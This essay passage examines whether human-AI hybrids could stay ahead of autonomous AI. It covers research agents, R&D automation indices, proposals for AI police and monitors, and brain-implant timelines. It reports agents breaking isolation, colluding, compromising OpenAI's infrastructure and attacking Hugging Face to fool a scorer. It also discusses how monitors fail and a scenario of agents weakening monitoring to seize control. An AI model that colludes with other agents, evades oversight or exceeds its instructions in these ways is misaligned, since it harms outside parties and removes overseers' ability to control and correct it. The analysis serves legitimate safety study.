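Research is a better test than fake hotel reviews, because a researcher has to decide what is worth doing and when to give up on it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agents had six days, $3,000 of model credit and further computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote each paper then graded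 the agents' work.

The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to fix only one technical fault, but also extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. The authors then rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' own, but the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and dropped them too soon. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Another tried a few signals that did not work and claimed that no such signal could work, which one author called "a huge leap". AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the authors later complained about, but the agents responded by adding caveats and never fundamentally changed direction after the first ten hours.

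The agents lacked a sense of which criticism was fatal. The battery researcher shows this sense when she asks about two discarded cells out of 24, and it may be her most valuable contribution. But Kirgis and colleagues tested only unsupervised agents, so their results do not show how much a human supervisor would have improved the papers. The graders judged only two papers, knew that an AI had written them, and had already answered the same questions in their own way. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models.

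Their colleagues' predictions show why no such gap should be treated as permanent. Before the experiment, nine of the 11 who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors they could not fix. They were wrong about the engineering, though most were right to expect poor judgement.

Anthropic has its own, weaker evidence that AI judgement is improving. The Decoder describes a test based on 129 points at which Anthropic's researchers had taken a less than ideal detour. Claude, the company's model, proposed a better next step in 64 per cent of them, up from 51 per cent. Because the researchers had gone wrong in every case, almost any different suggestion had a fair chance of being better. A fairer test would include moments when the researchers were right and count how often Claude proposed a worse step.

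### What the companies measure

The other figures on the human share of AI research come from the companies that do the research. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 working days of agent time for every day of human work. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention.

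This suggests that people were still contributing, but it does not prove that the agents needed them. A researcher might step in to rescue a failing experiment or to try a new idea. The count of successes also depends on an AI classifier's judgment. More than half of the successes involved an intervention, but in a substantial minority an agent did the equivalent of a person's morning or whole day of work without help.

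OpenAI also reports that high-level planning accounts for very little of the text its agents produce. This shouldn't reassure us much, because planning never takes many words. A four-word instruction like "Drop the first hypothesis" could settle what a team does for the next month. To measure who makes the plans, the company would have to count decisions and find out who made each one.

Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index in September 2026 to try to measure how people and AI share the work of its AI research and development. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company examined Slack messages and other internal records and rated the work on a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research group. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3 the AI "collaborates" and does large portions of a task under close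 direction. At AL4 it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than one per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work, including that 26 per cent, was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, so human supervisors can hardly have watched every step.

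The rise is large enough to take seriously even if the exact figures are wrong. Still, Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. METR (2026), an outside organisation that tests AI systems, had earlier reviewed a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small and such surveys are hard to answer accurately. That survey was separate from the new index, but both rely on Anthropic's account of itself.

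The word "leads" is also easy to misread. An agent that leads a task does most of the work, but a person still wrote the prompt and can reject the result. If the battery researcher asks for the highest safe water content and her agents do everything else, they lead the experiment in Anthropic's sense, but she chose its aim. Similarly, a correspondence player who copies every move from an engine adds nothing to its play but still decides whether to accept a draw. The scale would give the same rating to a supervisor who reads every result and one who approves them all unread.

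Testing whether people still have authority requires looking at what happens when they say no. According to OpenAI's report, the company discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and on 20 July 2026 it temporarily shut down the service it used for training, then brought it back under tighter restrictions. In August it further restricted work on its Astra model, and the computing devoted to models of that class fell by another 59 per cent within a week. People could evidently still stop the work, however useful the agents had become. Other models then took up computing equal to about 85 per cent of the reduction.

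## Policing a hybrid to prevent a second transition

OpenAI's staff could shut down the company's training service in July because they had found out what the agents were doing. In a second transition, people might find out too late. Turchin and colleagues want AI police to notice the danger while somebody can still act. They use the term for two different jobs: keeping any component of a hybrid from outgrowing its person, and keeping anyone else in the world from building an AI that would defeat the hybrid.

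### Inside the laboratory and outside it

In the battery researcher's laboratory, the police would look for an agent that opened accounts it did not need, hid results or took on work she never gave it. She or her employer could suspend the agent, or a monitoring program could do so automatically. The police could also point out that she had approved two hundred plans without opening any of them. They would have no offender to stop in that case, because she would be handing her decisions to the agent herself.

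Delay can be dangerous even within one laboratory. Suppose a rogue agent doubles the number of its copies every day, and her employer's security staff can track down at most 1,000. If they notice after five days, they have 32 copies to find. After ten days there are 1,024, and the staff fall further behind every day. By then the hybrid is probably lost, though a government or another company might still contain the agent.

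Police who watch the rest of the world need different evidence, such as large purchases of chips and electricity, or researchers who suddenly stop publishing. Turchin and colleagues recall that German scientists stopped publishing about uranium in 1939, which hinted that they were working on a bomb. The researcher has no right to search a competitor's data centre, so a government or an international body would have to act. If it acted late, the new AI might already be stronger than anything the police could send against it, and they would have no higher authority to call.

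Acting too early is also dangerous. A false alarm inside the laboratory wastes a day of the researcher's work, but one outside it might lead the police to close an innocent company or attack another country. Turchin and colleagues point out that if an American AI prevented China from creating its own, international law might treat this as an act of war.

### A net, a nanny or a treaty

Turchin and colleagues describe a net of AIs whose members restrain one another, so it has no separate police force. They compare the net to the immune system, which stops a single cancerous cell from growing without limit. The members need to have different goals, gain from cooperation, and have some peaceful way to settle disputes. Turchin and colleagues suggest that even very ambitious AIs might not need to fight, because they could expand into space in different directions.

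Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss a similar proposal by the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, in which a community of roughly equally intelligent AGIs would stop any member that misbehaved. They object that this works only if misbehaviour is the exception. If most of the AGIs have flawed goals, they might unite against people instead. Even a network a hundred times more intelligent than a purely human one could meet a more sophisticated AGI it could not stop.

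The police could instead have deliberately limited abilities. Turchin and colleagues suggest building them from Drexler's bounded services, or from many uploads that are each only moderately capable. They also suggest selling cheap "mind-bricks", ready-trained AIs with built-in safety measures, which would remove much of the commercial reason to build anything more dangerous. Uploads would need policing themselves, because in Bostrom's account emulated researchers build the more powerful AI.

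In 2012 Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", an AGI somewhat more intelligent than people that would keep the planet under control while people worked out how to build something better. It would have an explicit set of goals, links to worldwide surveillance and a huge force of robots. As Sotala and Yampolskiy describe it, the Nanny would also help to abolish disease and poverty, and would hand over to a more intelligent AGI after a fixed period. It would therefore only postpone the move to more capable AI, perhaps until people were ready for it.

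Goertzel and Pitt acknowledged that the Nanny would have to come to power ethically, might behave unpredictably despite everyone's efforts, and might be harder to build than an AGI that improved itself dramatically. Turchin and colleagues describe a more modest Nanny whose ability comes mainly from an enormous store of data and ready-made solutions. It would be too big to leak onto the internet, and its neural networks would be so opaque that it could not easily improve them. This opacity seems a strange safety feature, since it would also make it hard for people to find out what the Nanny was doing.

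A "Narrow AI Nanny" would use only AI that is good at particular jobs, such as searching surveillance records for signs of forbidden research. This avoids putting a superintelligence in charge, but whoever ran the system would still need the power to enter laboratories all over the world. Turchin and colleagues describe how a superpower might get that power by using AI to calculate nuclear war scenarios well enough that it could strike first with little fear of retaliation. They warn that plans to take over the world with AI would encourage countries to militarise it. A safety plan that begins with a nuclear threat could also easily kill more people than it saved.

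Bostrom's singleton could also come about by treaty. Sotala and Yampolskiy report Shulman's suggestion that AIs could serve as inspectors. An inspector might see all of a country's secrets but be able to report only violations, so a government could let it in without revealing its weapons designs. If every major power accepted such inspectors and backed them with force, they would form a singleton for this one purpose and could otherwise remain separate countries.

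Turchin and colleagues consider a United Nations agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites. They think it would need to act much faster than the nuclear agency and might need cyber weapons, or even nuclear ones, which would make it a kind of world government. They expect little support for this unless AI first causes a spectacular accident. Inspectors could look for chip factories, of which Turchin and colleagues counted only about 200 in the world in 2019, and for large investments, which Sotala and Yampolskiy note are usually required for advanced research and are big enough to detect. But Goertzel and Pitt found no clear line between narrow AI and AGI, so it would be hard to define what a treaty banned.

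### Who polices the police

Police that are weaker than their target may fail to detect or stop it. Using police that are just as strong requires solving the alignment problem, which the hybrid was supposed to avoid, because they could themselves take over if their goals don't match people's.

Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that enforcing the law on very powerful AIs "could not be left to just humans or narrow AIs", and the same applies to policing hybrids. In a footnote, they mention a possible exception if people use technology to keep up with AGIs. The police could then be hybrids themselves. But each officer would have AI agents that might outgrow her, so she would need to be policed too.

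Stuart Armstrong proposed a chain of monitors in which a person checks an AI slightly more intelligent than herself, that AI checks a slightly more intelligent one, and so on up to the superintelligence. If each link judged the next correctly 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all the judgements in a chain of ten would be correct only about 60 per cent of the time. Armstrong recognised that a link might misjudge a smarter mind or that communication might break down. Sotala and Yampolskiy think the chain replaces the problem of building one safe AI with a possibly harder problem involving several.

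A defender could reply that checking is often easier than doing, so an AI that only had to recognise danger might need much less ability than the AI it watched. An accountant can sometimes find fraud in a company she could never run, but only if she can understand its records. A superintelligence might have a plan that nobody weaker could recognise as a plan.

The philosophical and technical work might not be smaller either. Muehlhauser and Salamon objected that making an AI Nanny safe would require solving almost all the safety problems of a self-improving AI. Turchin and colleagues accept this for a highly intelligent Nanny, but hope that a weaker one could control research while people could still control it.

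Such a middle range probably exists before anyone has built a superintelligence. At that stage the police deal with companies, buildings and chips, which people already know how to inspect. Once a superintelligence is running, people may be unable to control anything strong enough to stop it. AI police therefore look much more plausible as a way to prevent a dangerous AI from being built than to stop one afterwards.

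If somebody built police that were both very powerful and trustworthy, the case for hybrids would be much weaker. Sotala and Yampolskiy observe that the right design for a safe AGI could lead to a good outcome by itself. People might still want a human core because they preferred to be governed by a person, but they would no longer need one to avoid the alignment problem.

### The Hugging Face incident

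A net of AIs protects only if its members are willing to act against one another. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents accidentally provided some evidence on this. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what happened. The investigation was for METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies the risks of AI.

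OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into software, and had unintentionally given some of them impossible exercises. OpenAI says it intends agents to stay isolated from one another in most of its training and tests, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem mainly to have been looking for information that would help them fool the program that scored their exercises.

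Each agent had its own exercise to pass, but Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writes that some risked failing theirs so that the group could learn something. Agents pressed one another to make such sacrifices, and they often helped when it did nothing for their own task. They also joined the attack knowing that it was outside their instructions, and Wijk and colleagues quote some that did so.

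There were exceptions. In the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the LessWrong copy of the report, readers praised an agent that judged the activity malicious and stayed away. They also thanked one that vetoed a plan to deceive people, although that agent had carried out part of the attack itself. So an agent can object to what its peers are doing, but neither objection prevented the attack.

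This is evidence against the idea that separate AIs will check one another without special arrangements, but it is weaker evidence against a net designed for the purpose. Many of these agents faced the same problem and were trying to fool the same scorer, and one unreleased model produced most of the activity. Turchin and colleagues' net, by contrast, requires members with different goals. OpenAI had not asked the agents to watch one another, and agents with that job might have behaved differently. Most of the tens of thousands of agents it launched took no part, though many of those may never have found the message board.

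If the battery researcher's four agents are copies of one model, she should not expect the simulation agent to report the coordinator. A monitor from another company, built on a different model and with no stake in her projects, would be more likely to do so, but it might still fail because different models can share the same flaws.

The incident also shows that detection can come late. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. The first messages appeared on 8 July, and the attack began on 11 July. Activity fell after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, but Wijk and colleagues do not know why so many ended then.

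In an August essay written in a personal capacity, Cotra says she thinks agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company within six months. They might then recruit newer models, weaken the monitoring and gradually gain control as the company handed them more of its work. This would be very close to a second transition, and it wouldn't require anyone to have an implant. She considers the incident more than halfway from the cheating known six months before to a full AI takeover.

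That may be too strong. One reader suggested that the agents were simply trying very hard to complete a task and hid information because it helped. The agents were trying to deceive a scoring program, and Cotra accepts that they did little to hide from people. But if such an operation affected people, it would matter little to them that it had started with a test.

Wijk and colleagues also faced the problem of checking the AIs that do the checking. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and too little time to read them, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a minor part in the incident. In one case, the AI analyst failed to say clearly that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. A second AI then suggested that the first had perhaps made the behaviour sound too worrying. The investigators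 found no evidence that either had done this on purpose. But they discovered the mistake only because people had examined that case themselves, which isn't possible for every case.

### Many monitors, built-in limits and reserved decisions

Weak police may be more useful in large numbers. If one monitor catches a tenth of all serious misconduct, 30 independent ones will together catch about 96 per cent. OpenAI claims in its technical report on the incident that safeguards it uses in its products would have recognised the attack as unsafe. If so, ordinary monitoring might have been enough, had the company used it in the tests.

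The calculation depends heavily on the monitors being independent, which 30 copies of one model would hardly be. Using many monitors also produces more false alarms. If each independent monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in a hundred, the 30 together will flag about 26 per cent of harmless actions. Somebody then has to decide which alarms matter. One of the LessWrong readers imagined an employee who handles alarms from hundreds or thousands of agents and sees only summaries written by other AIs.

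Many weak monitors are still worth having because they should catch careless or hurried misconduct, and an attack that involves 700 agents gives them many chances to detect it. They offer much less protection against an AI that has learned what they detect and has time to plan.

Another reply is to limit the components so they need less policing. The battery researcher could forbid her coordinator to upgrade itself, or give it a fixed budget. Sotala and Yampolskiy survey more ambitious versions. Engineers could give an AI goals that are easy to satisfy, so it would gain little from seizing more resources. They could limit its goals mainly to the near future, which would discourage long-term plans, or require it to consult people and other AIs before it changed itself.

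Sotala and Yampolskiy think such limits may be useful but would not rely on them alone, particularly for a superintelligence. A sufficiently capable AI might try to find a way around a restriction. Competition also gives companies a reason to loosen the limits, and those the researcher built into her own agents would not slow down a rival.

A law that reserved certain decisions to people could apply to both rivals. It might, for example, allow only a named person to approve the training of a more capable model or give an agent control of a data centre. If every company had to wait for a signature, none would fall behind the others by waiting. This makes the legal reply more promising than the other two for policing rivals, although it would not bind a country that refuses to pass the law or stop a laboratory from breaking it in secret.

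But a signature does not prove that anyone has made a judgement. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe concerns about APACHE, a program that gives doctors medical advice. As doctors came to trust it, they might begin to follow its recommendations automatically and find them harder and harder to challenge. Officials already follow procedures strictly so that nobody can blame them for a mistake, and the advice of a very capable AI would protect them even better. The operators of some missile defence systems have only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan.

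Reserved decisions should therefore be few, and slow enough for people to understand. Whether to build a data centre is a suitable one, because building one takes months and leaves plenty of evidence, unlike the hundreds of small choices an agent makes in an afternoon. The law could keep a person in charge of how powerful her agents became, but could not ensure that she understood everything they did with that power.

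### The power of the police

To prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI, police must know a great deal about everyone who might. Sotala and Yampolskiy call surveillance on this scale ethically problematic and doubt that the public would accept it solely to reduce AI risk. They report Walker's argument that surveillance must respect privacy to be effective, because people will otherwise sabotage it. Walker suggested that the system could automatically remove personal details, but researchers have repeatedly identified people in supposedly anonymous data.

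Surveillance would be especially intrusive inside a hybrid. To check whether the coordinator was carrying out the researcher's wishes, the police would need to know what she wanted. They might demand recordings from her implant, which could include words she had only imagined. An inspector that could report only violations would help, but she would have to trust whoever decided what counted as a violation.

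David Brin proposes a "transparent society", in which surveillance is everywhere but citizens can also watch the authorities. This could expose a corrupt official more easily than a secret police force would. It seems less useful when the authorities' decisions come from an AI that citizens cannot understand. Publishing the details of dangerous AI research might also help someone copy it.

A state or a small group could also take over the police. Goertzel's Nanny would need surveillance and robots powerful enough to overcome any opponent, so whoever controlled it would have that power. A government might declare a hybrid dangerous simply because it belonged to a rival. A good person at the core of the Nanny would reduce this risk, but the choice of that person would matter even more than in an ordinary hybrid, because nobody could stop a bad one.

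The plan to hand over power after a fixed period has the same weakness. When the time came, those in charge could say that the world was not ready, and they might be right. If people were strong enough to remove them, the Nanny might be too weak to control a superintelligence. Otherwise, the handover would depend on the Nanny's goals or its owners' goodwill.

Turchin and colleagues warn that a country might launch a nuclear strike to stop a rival from creating an AI designed to prevent all others. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, the economist James Miller suggests that even a rival's apparent closeness to AGI might provoke a war. This risk makes treaty inspectors look much safer than a unilateral Nanny, though they would be slower and easier to obstruct.

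Turchin and colleagues also cite Seth Baum's more practical objection that calls for draconian surveillance make the effort to build beneficial AI look like the problem. The police would depend on AI researchers to report suspicious work, and researchers who came to see themselves as suspects would probably report less.

### Oversight in late 2026

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident is a good example of what outside evaluators can do now. Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI. The company chose the period they examined, agreed on seven questions and could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. They could not question the model mainly responsible for the attack, and their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training and the later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure.

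One LessWrong reader's conclusion that nobody should call such a report independent seems too harsh. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice when their data proved incomplete and gave them more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts. Wijk and colleagues say the company removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They also openly acknowledge that they knew a damaging report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about editing and redaction.

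METR has called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and examine the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The reader who criticised the investigation wanted laws to make companies cooperate after a serious incident and give investigators the kind of access that American investigators have after a plane crash.

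The European Union's AI Act already requires some oversight. Companies must assess the risks of their most capable general-purpose models and report serious incidents, and the European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. But these rules concern models that companies offer on the European market. OpenAI did not intend to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and a company may use its most capable system internally for months before offering it to customers.

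These arrangements are closer to accident investigation than to policing. Outside evaluators can find out what went wrong inside a company and recommend changes, which could help a hybrid's owner keep its agents under control. But they cannot watch the agents continuously or order the company to stop. They also need to know where to look, and a laboratory that built a more powerful AI in secret would have no reason to invite them in.

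## Whether hybrids could arrive before autonomous superintelligence

If governments could find and stop every secret laboratory, there would be no deadline for developing hybrids. Otherwise, someone has to build a hybrid powerful enough to matter before anyone builds an autonomous superintelligence. This is the easiest of the four premises to quantify, but the obvious numbers are a poor guide.

### Two doubling times

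Neuroscience has its own version of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Stevenson and Kording (2011), in *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis*, found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years for five decades. Their estimate, based on 56 studies, was 7.4 years (Musacchio, 2026, *Revisiting the Moore’s law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*). They expected recordings of about 1,000 neurons within 15 years, and laboratories now routinely record hundreds to thousands.

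Later estimates are shorter. Stevenson lowered his own to six years, according to xcorr's blog post *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021). The post re-analysed the data and estimated 4.5 years, or 3.6 if progress is itself speeding up. Stevenson then tried other models and got 4.5 to 5.6 years. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) added newer papers and estimated 5.2 years for electrodes and 1.6 for imaging, in which a microscope films neurons that glow when active.

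METR measures an AI agent's "time horizon", the length of task it has a 50 per cent chance of completing. The tasks are mostly in software, and their length is the time they take human experts. In January METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with 109 days on an older set of tasks. It published an update with much longer tasks on 20 November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports at second hand that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months, and that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

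If something doubles every d years, then after T years it has grown by:

growth = 2^(T/d)

Over six years, the difference is enormous.

| What grows | Doubling time | Growth in six years |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded with electrodes, 2011 estimate | 7.4 years | 1.8 times |
| Neurons recorded with electrodes, 2024 estimate | 5.2 years | 2.2 times |
| Neurons recorded with imaging | 1.6 years | 13 times |
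| Length of AI's tasks, November 2026 estimate | 3.6 months | 1 million times |
| Length of AI's tasks, January 2026 estimate | 89 days | 26 million times |

The last two rows are not reliable forecasts. A million working weeks is about 20,000 years of one person's work, so METR could not pay someone to attempt a task that long. Changing the doubling time by about three weeks also changes the answer 25-fold.

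### Why the trends are hard to compare

A neuron count measures how much data comes out of a brain, while a time horizon measures how difficult a task an AI can do. Doubling the number of neurons recorded doesn't double an implant's usefulness. When Stevenson and Kording used some neurons to predict the activity of others, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number recorded, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 neurons helped about as much as going from 500 to 1,000. But T15 got accurate speech from only 256 electrodes. A slow rise in neuron counts therefore doesn't prove that implants are improving slowly.

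Much of the trend in neurons recorded also comes from animals. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) points out that the imaging methods now approaching a million neurons depend on genetically modified animals, and that "recording from N neurons" has come to mean different things as the methods multiplied. Neuroscientists cannot use these imaging methods in patients, whereas an AI company can release its best model to the public within months.

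More importantly, a hybrid contains AI. When the battery researcher's employer installs a better model, her agents improve at the AI rate, and only the link to her brain improves at the slower rate. A slow link would leave her hybrid far behind only if the link were the bottleneck. In the work described so far, she spends much more time reading and thinking than sending orders.

METR's trend has weaknesses of its own. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of five to 66 hours. In May, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. METR also says that its tasks are "cleaner" than real work, because they are self-contained and a program can usually score the result. Witkin goes much further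 in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the chart provides almost no information about whether AI will replace workers, partly because METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people.

The November update did include some tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This favours hybrids, since the human core is supposed to supply judgement, but nobody knows how long the gap will last.

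Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's chart with what AI companies report about their own research. Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from the chart gives times 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take a year and a half at the latest rate, so by itself it would not delay superintelligence much. But Naam finds that the length of real tasks AI could do at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart predicted. If that continues, the delay could be many years.

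AI is quickly getting better at real research. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks by themselves in October, up from 23 per cent in March. Nobody has built an implant that makes healthy people reason better, so there is no comparable trend for implants.

### From paralysed patients to healthy people

How long such an implant would take depends largely on trials and surgery, which do not follow a doubling curve. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave Neuralink permission for human tests in May 2023, and the company performed its first implantation in January 2024, according to AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026). On 25 November 2026, Neuralink announced that the FDA had allowed it to start LINK, a pivotal trial, which is designed to produce the main evidence for approval.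 Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, stresses that the FDA has approved the trial but not the device. Neuralink did not say how many people would take part or when the trial would end.

Neuralink plans to follow participants for about 24 months after surgery, Takvim reports in *Düşünceyle cihaz kontrolünde yeni dönem*. If surgeons operated on the last participant at the end of 2027, follow-up would run to the end of 2029, and the FDA would then have to review the results. Musk expects AI to surpass all humans combined by about 2031, so by his forecast Neuralink might have a product for paralysed patients only a year or so before that.

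LINK is also limited to participants with little or no use of both hands or arms, so success would not show that the implant could enhance a healthy person.

Healthy people would need much stronger evidence of safety. Neuralink has implanted its device in just over 30 people. Even if none of the first 30 had suffered a particular serious complication, the true risk could still be nearly ten per cent, because at that rate there would be about a five per cent chance of seeing no cases among 30 people. To show with the same confidence that the risk was below one in a thousand, researchers would need to implant the device in about 3,000 people without a single case. A man who cannot speak might reasonably accept a one per cent risk of a serious bleed, but if a million healthy people accepted the same risk, about 10,000 of them would have one.

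A human core might also need her implant to last for decades. T15 has used his for nearly two years, and LINK will cover about the same period. If an implant lasted ten years, someone who received her first at 30 would need three more operations before she turned 70. She might want them sooner, because the AI the implant connects to would be out of date within months.

Surgery limits how many people could get implants, which is an obstacle to Musk's hope that everyone will have one. Even if the number of Neuralink users doubled every year, it would take 15 years to go from 30 to about a million. A plan that relied on a single enhanced person would avoid this problem, but its outcome would depend on that person's character.

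FDA approval of an implant for patients might make it available to healthy people sooner than a separate trial would, since American doctors can generally use an approved device for purposes the FDA has not reviewed. A surgeon would still have to be willing to operate on a healthy brain, and the recipient would have to want the implant despite already being able to speak and type. Some people might volunteer out of curiosity or ambition, but most would probably wait until others had clearly benefited.

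Even if all of this goes well, the result could be only a healthy person who moves a cursor by thinking. Nobody yet knows how to write complex thoughts into her brain. Animal researchers have better tools for this than surgeons do. With optogenetics, they genetically alter neurons so that light can switch chosen cells on or off, and Musacchio mentions a probe under development that would record neurons and control them with light at the same time. Researchers might eventually use such tools to learn how to write a thought, but using them in a healthy person would mean genetically altering her brain cells as well as operating on her.

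### Replacing brain tissue or adding to it

Surgeons could connect a brain to organoids, pieces of brain tissue that scientists grow from stem cells, as well as to computer chips. Kitamura (2025) considers both in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, and judges that adding to the brain scales better than replacing parts of it, because any replacement has to fit inside the skull.

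Kitamura then argues that implants face a different limit. A person can give genuine consent only by using her own brain, so a faster machine does not let her consent to more than her brain can process. The information that has to pass between the brain and the machine for a decision (I) cannot exceed the brain's capacity (Φ), however powerful the machine is. Kitamura counts an added organoid as part of the brain, so it raises Φ. But a larger organoid also poses a greater threat to the person's identity, and Kitamura concludes that a combination of implant and organoid would work best.

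The argument about consent is a useful way to describe what happens when the battery researcher approves plans she has no time to read. The conclusion about organoids is much weaker, because Kitamura has no data and assumes that organoids can grow without limit, that their tissue would serve the person's own judgement, and that machines pose no risk to identity. Connecting an organoid and an implant to a human brain also remains a problem for future research.

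Kitamura acknowledges that the analysis leaves out how quickly each technology would improve, which is what matters in a race. In the model, AI's ability grows exponentially. If it doubled every year, AI would have 1,024 times the ability of one human brain ten years after matching it, and a person would have to add the equivalent of 1,023 brains to keep up.

Genetic enhancement would be slower still, because the enhanced people have to grow up. A child born in 2028 would not turn 25 until 2053.

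Whole brain emulation is even less developed than implants. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people work on it directly. It also reports that no method can yet record individual spikes from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Participants in a workshop described in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* rated emulation as potentially the most useful contribution of neuroscience to AI safety, but also the least feasible.

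### If AI speeds up neuroscience

Past rates could be misleading if AI starts doing much of the neuroscience, as it already does in mapping how neurons connect. To make these maps, researchers slice a brain very thinly, photograph the slices and trace each cell through them. Zanichelli and colleagues report that faster microscopes and AI have cut the cost from about $16,500 a neuron, for a tiny worm, to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae.

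Trials are harder to speed up than laboratory work. Suppose an enhancing implant would take eight years of laboratory work and four years of trials. If AI made the laboratory work ten times as fast, the implant would arrive in 4.8 years instead of 12. Speeding up the laboratory work further could save less than another year, so a larger saving would require regulators to accept shorter trials.

AI speeds up AI research too. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace on well-defined tasks, as Infobae reports in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI use. Both figures are very uncertain, and the pace could be anywhere from 1.3 to three times the earlier one. Before the report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence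 METR considered most useful.

This reply works only if AI helps implant development more than it helps AI development, and does so early. An AI that could work out how the brain represents complex thought and design a safe way to add to it might already be close to the superintelligence that the implant was meant to forestall.

### Hybrids without surgery

A headset that anyone could buy would spread much faster than an implant that requires surgery, but it would need to detect enough through the skull to be better than speaking or typing. EEG and brain scanners can observe the whole brain from outside, but Zanichelli and colleagues note that they cannot pick out single neurons or spikes. Imaging with light is improving fastest, but it relies on altered neurons, and tissue scatters light. Merge Labs hopes to do better with ultrasound. Even an excellent headset would mostly help a healthy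 person send commands a few seconds sooner, unless it could also write to the brain.

An exocortex, by contrast, doesn't need a link to the brain, and people already use one. In October, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, 62 per cent more than in September. That would be $600,000 a year over 250 working days. The heaviest tenth of users used at least $23,000 worth a day. This way of working is close to the division of labour that Licklider proposed in 1960.

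If such people count as hybrids, then hybrids have arrived before superintelligence. They can adopt each new model almost as soon as it exists, without surgery or a clinical trial. This is the best answer to the worry that hybrids will arrive too late, and it makes implants look largely irrelevant to which comes first.

It does so by leaving the human brain as it is. The arrangement therefore works only if people who read, think and decide at their present speed can keep directing agents that improve every few months. OpenAI says that humans remain central to its research, and its agents are still uneven. They succeeded on their own in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but in only 25 per cent of those that required writing code to run finished models. People have an obvious role while those gaps last, but the reply holds only if they keep real authority after the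 gaps close.

Musk wanted a world in which nobody had a large advantage, but few people can spend $600,000 a year on agents. Even if prices fall, companies can still keep their best models to themselves.

### Slowing AI down

Supporters of hybrids could also try to delay autonomous superintelligence. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Altman and Musk, the best-known supporters of merging with AI, endorsed his call.

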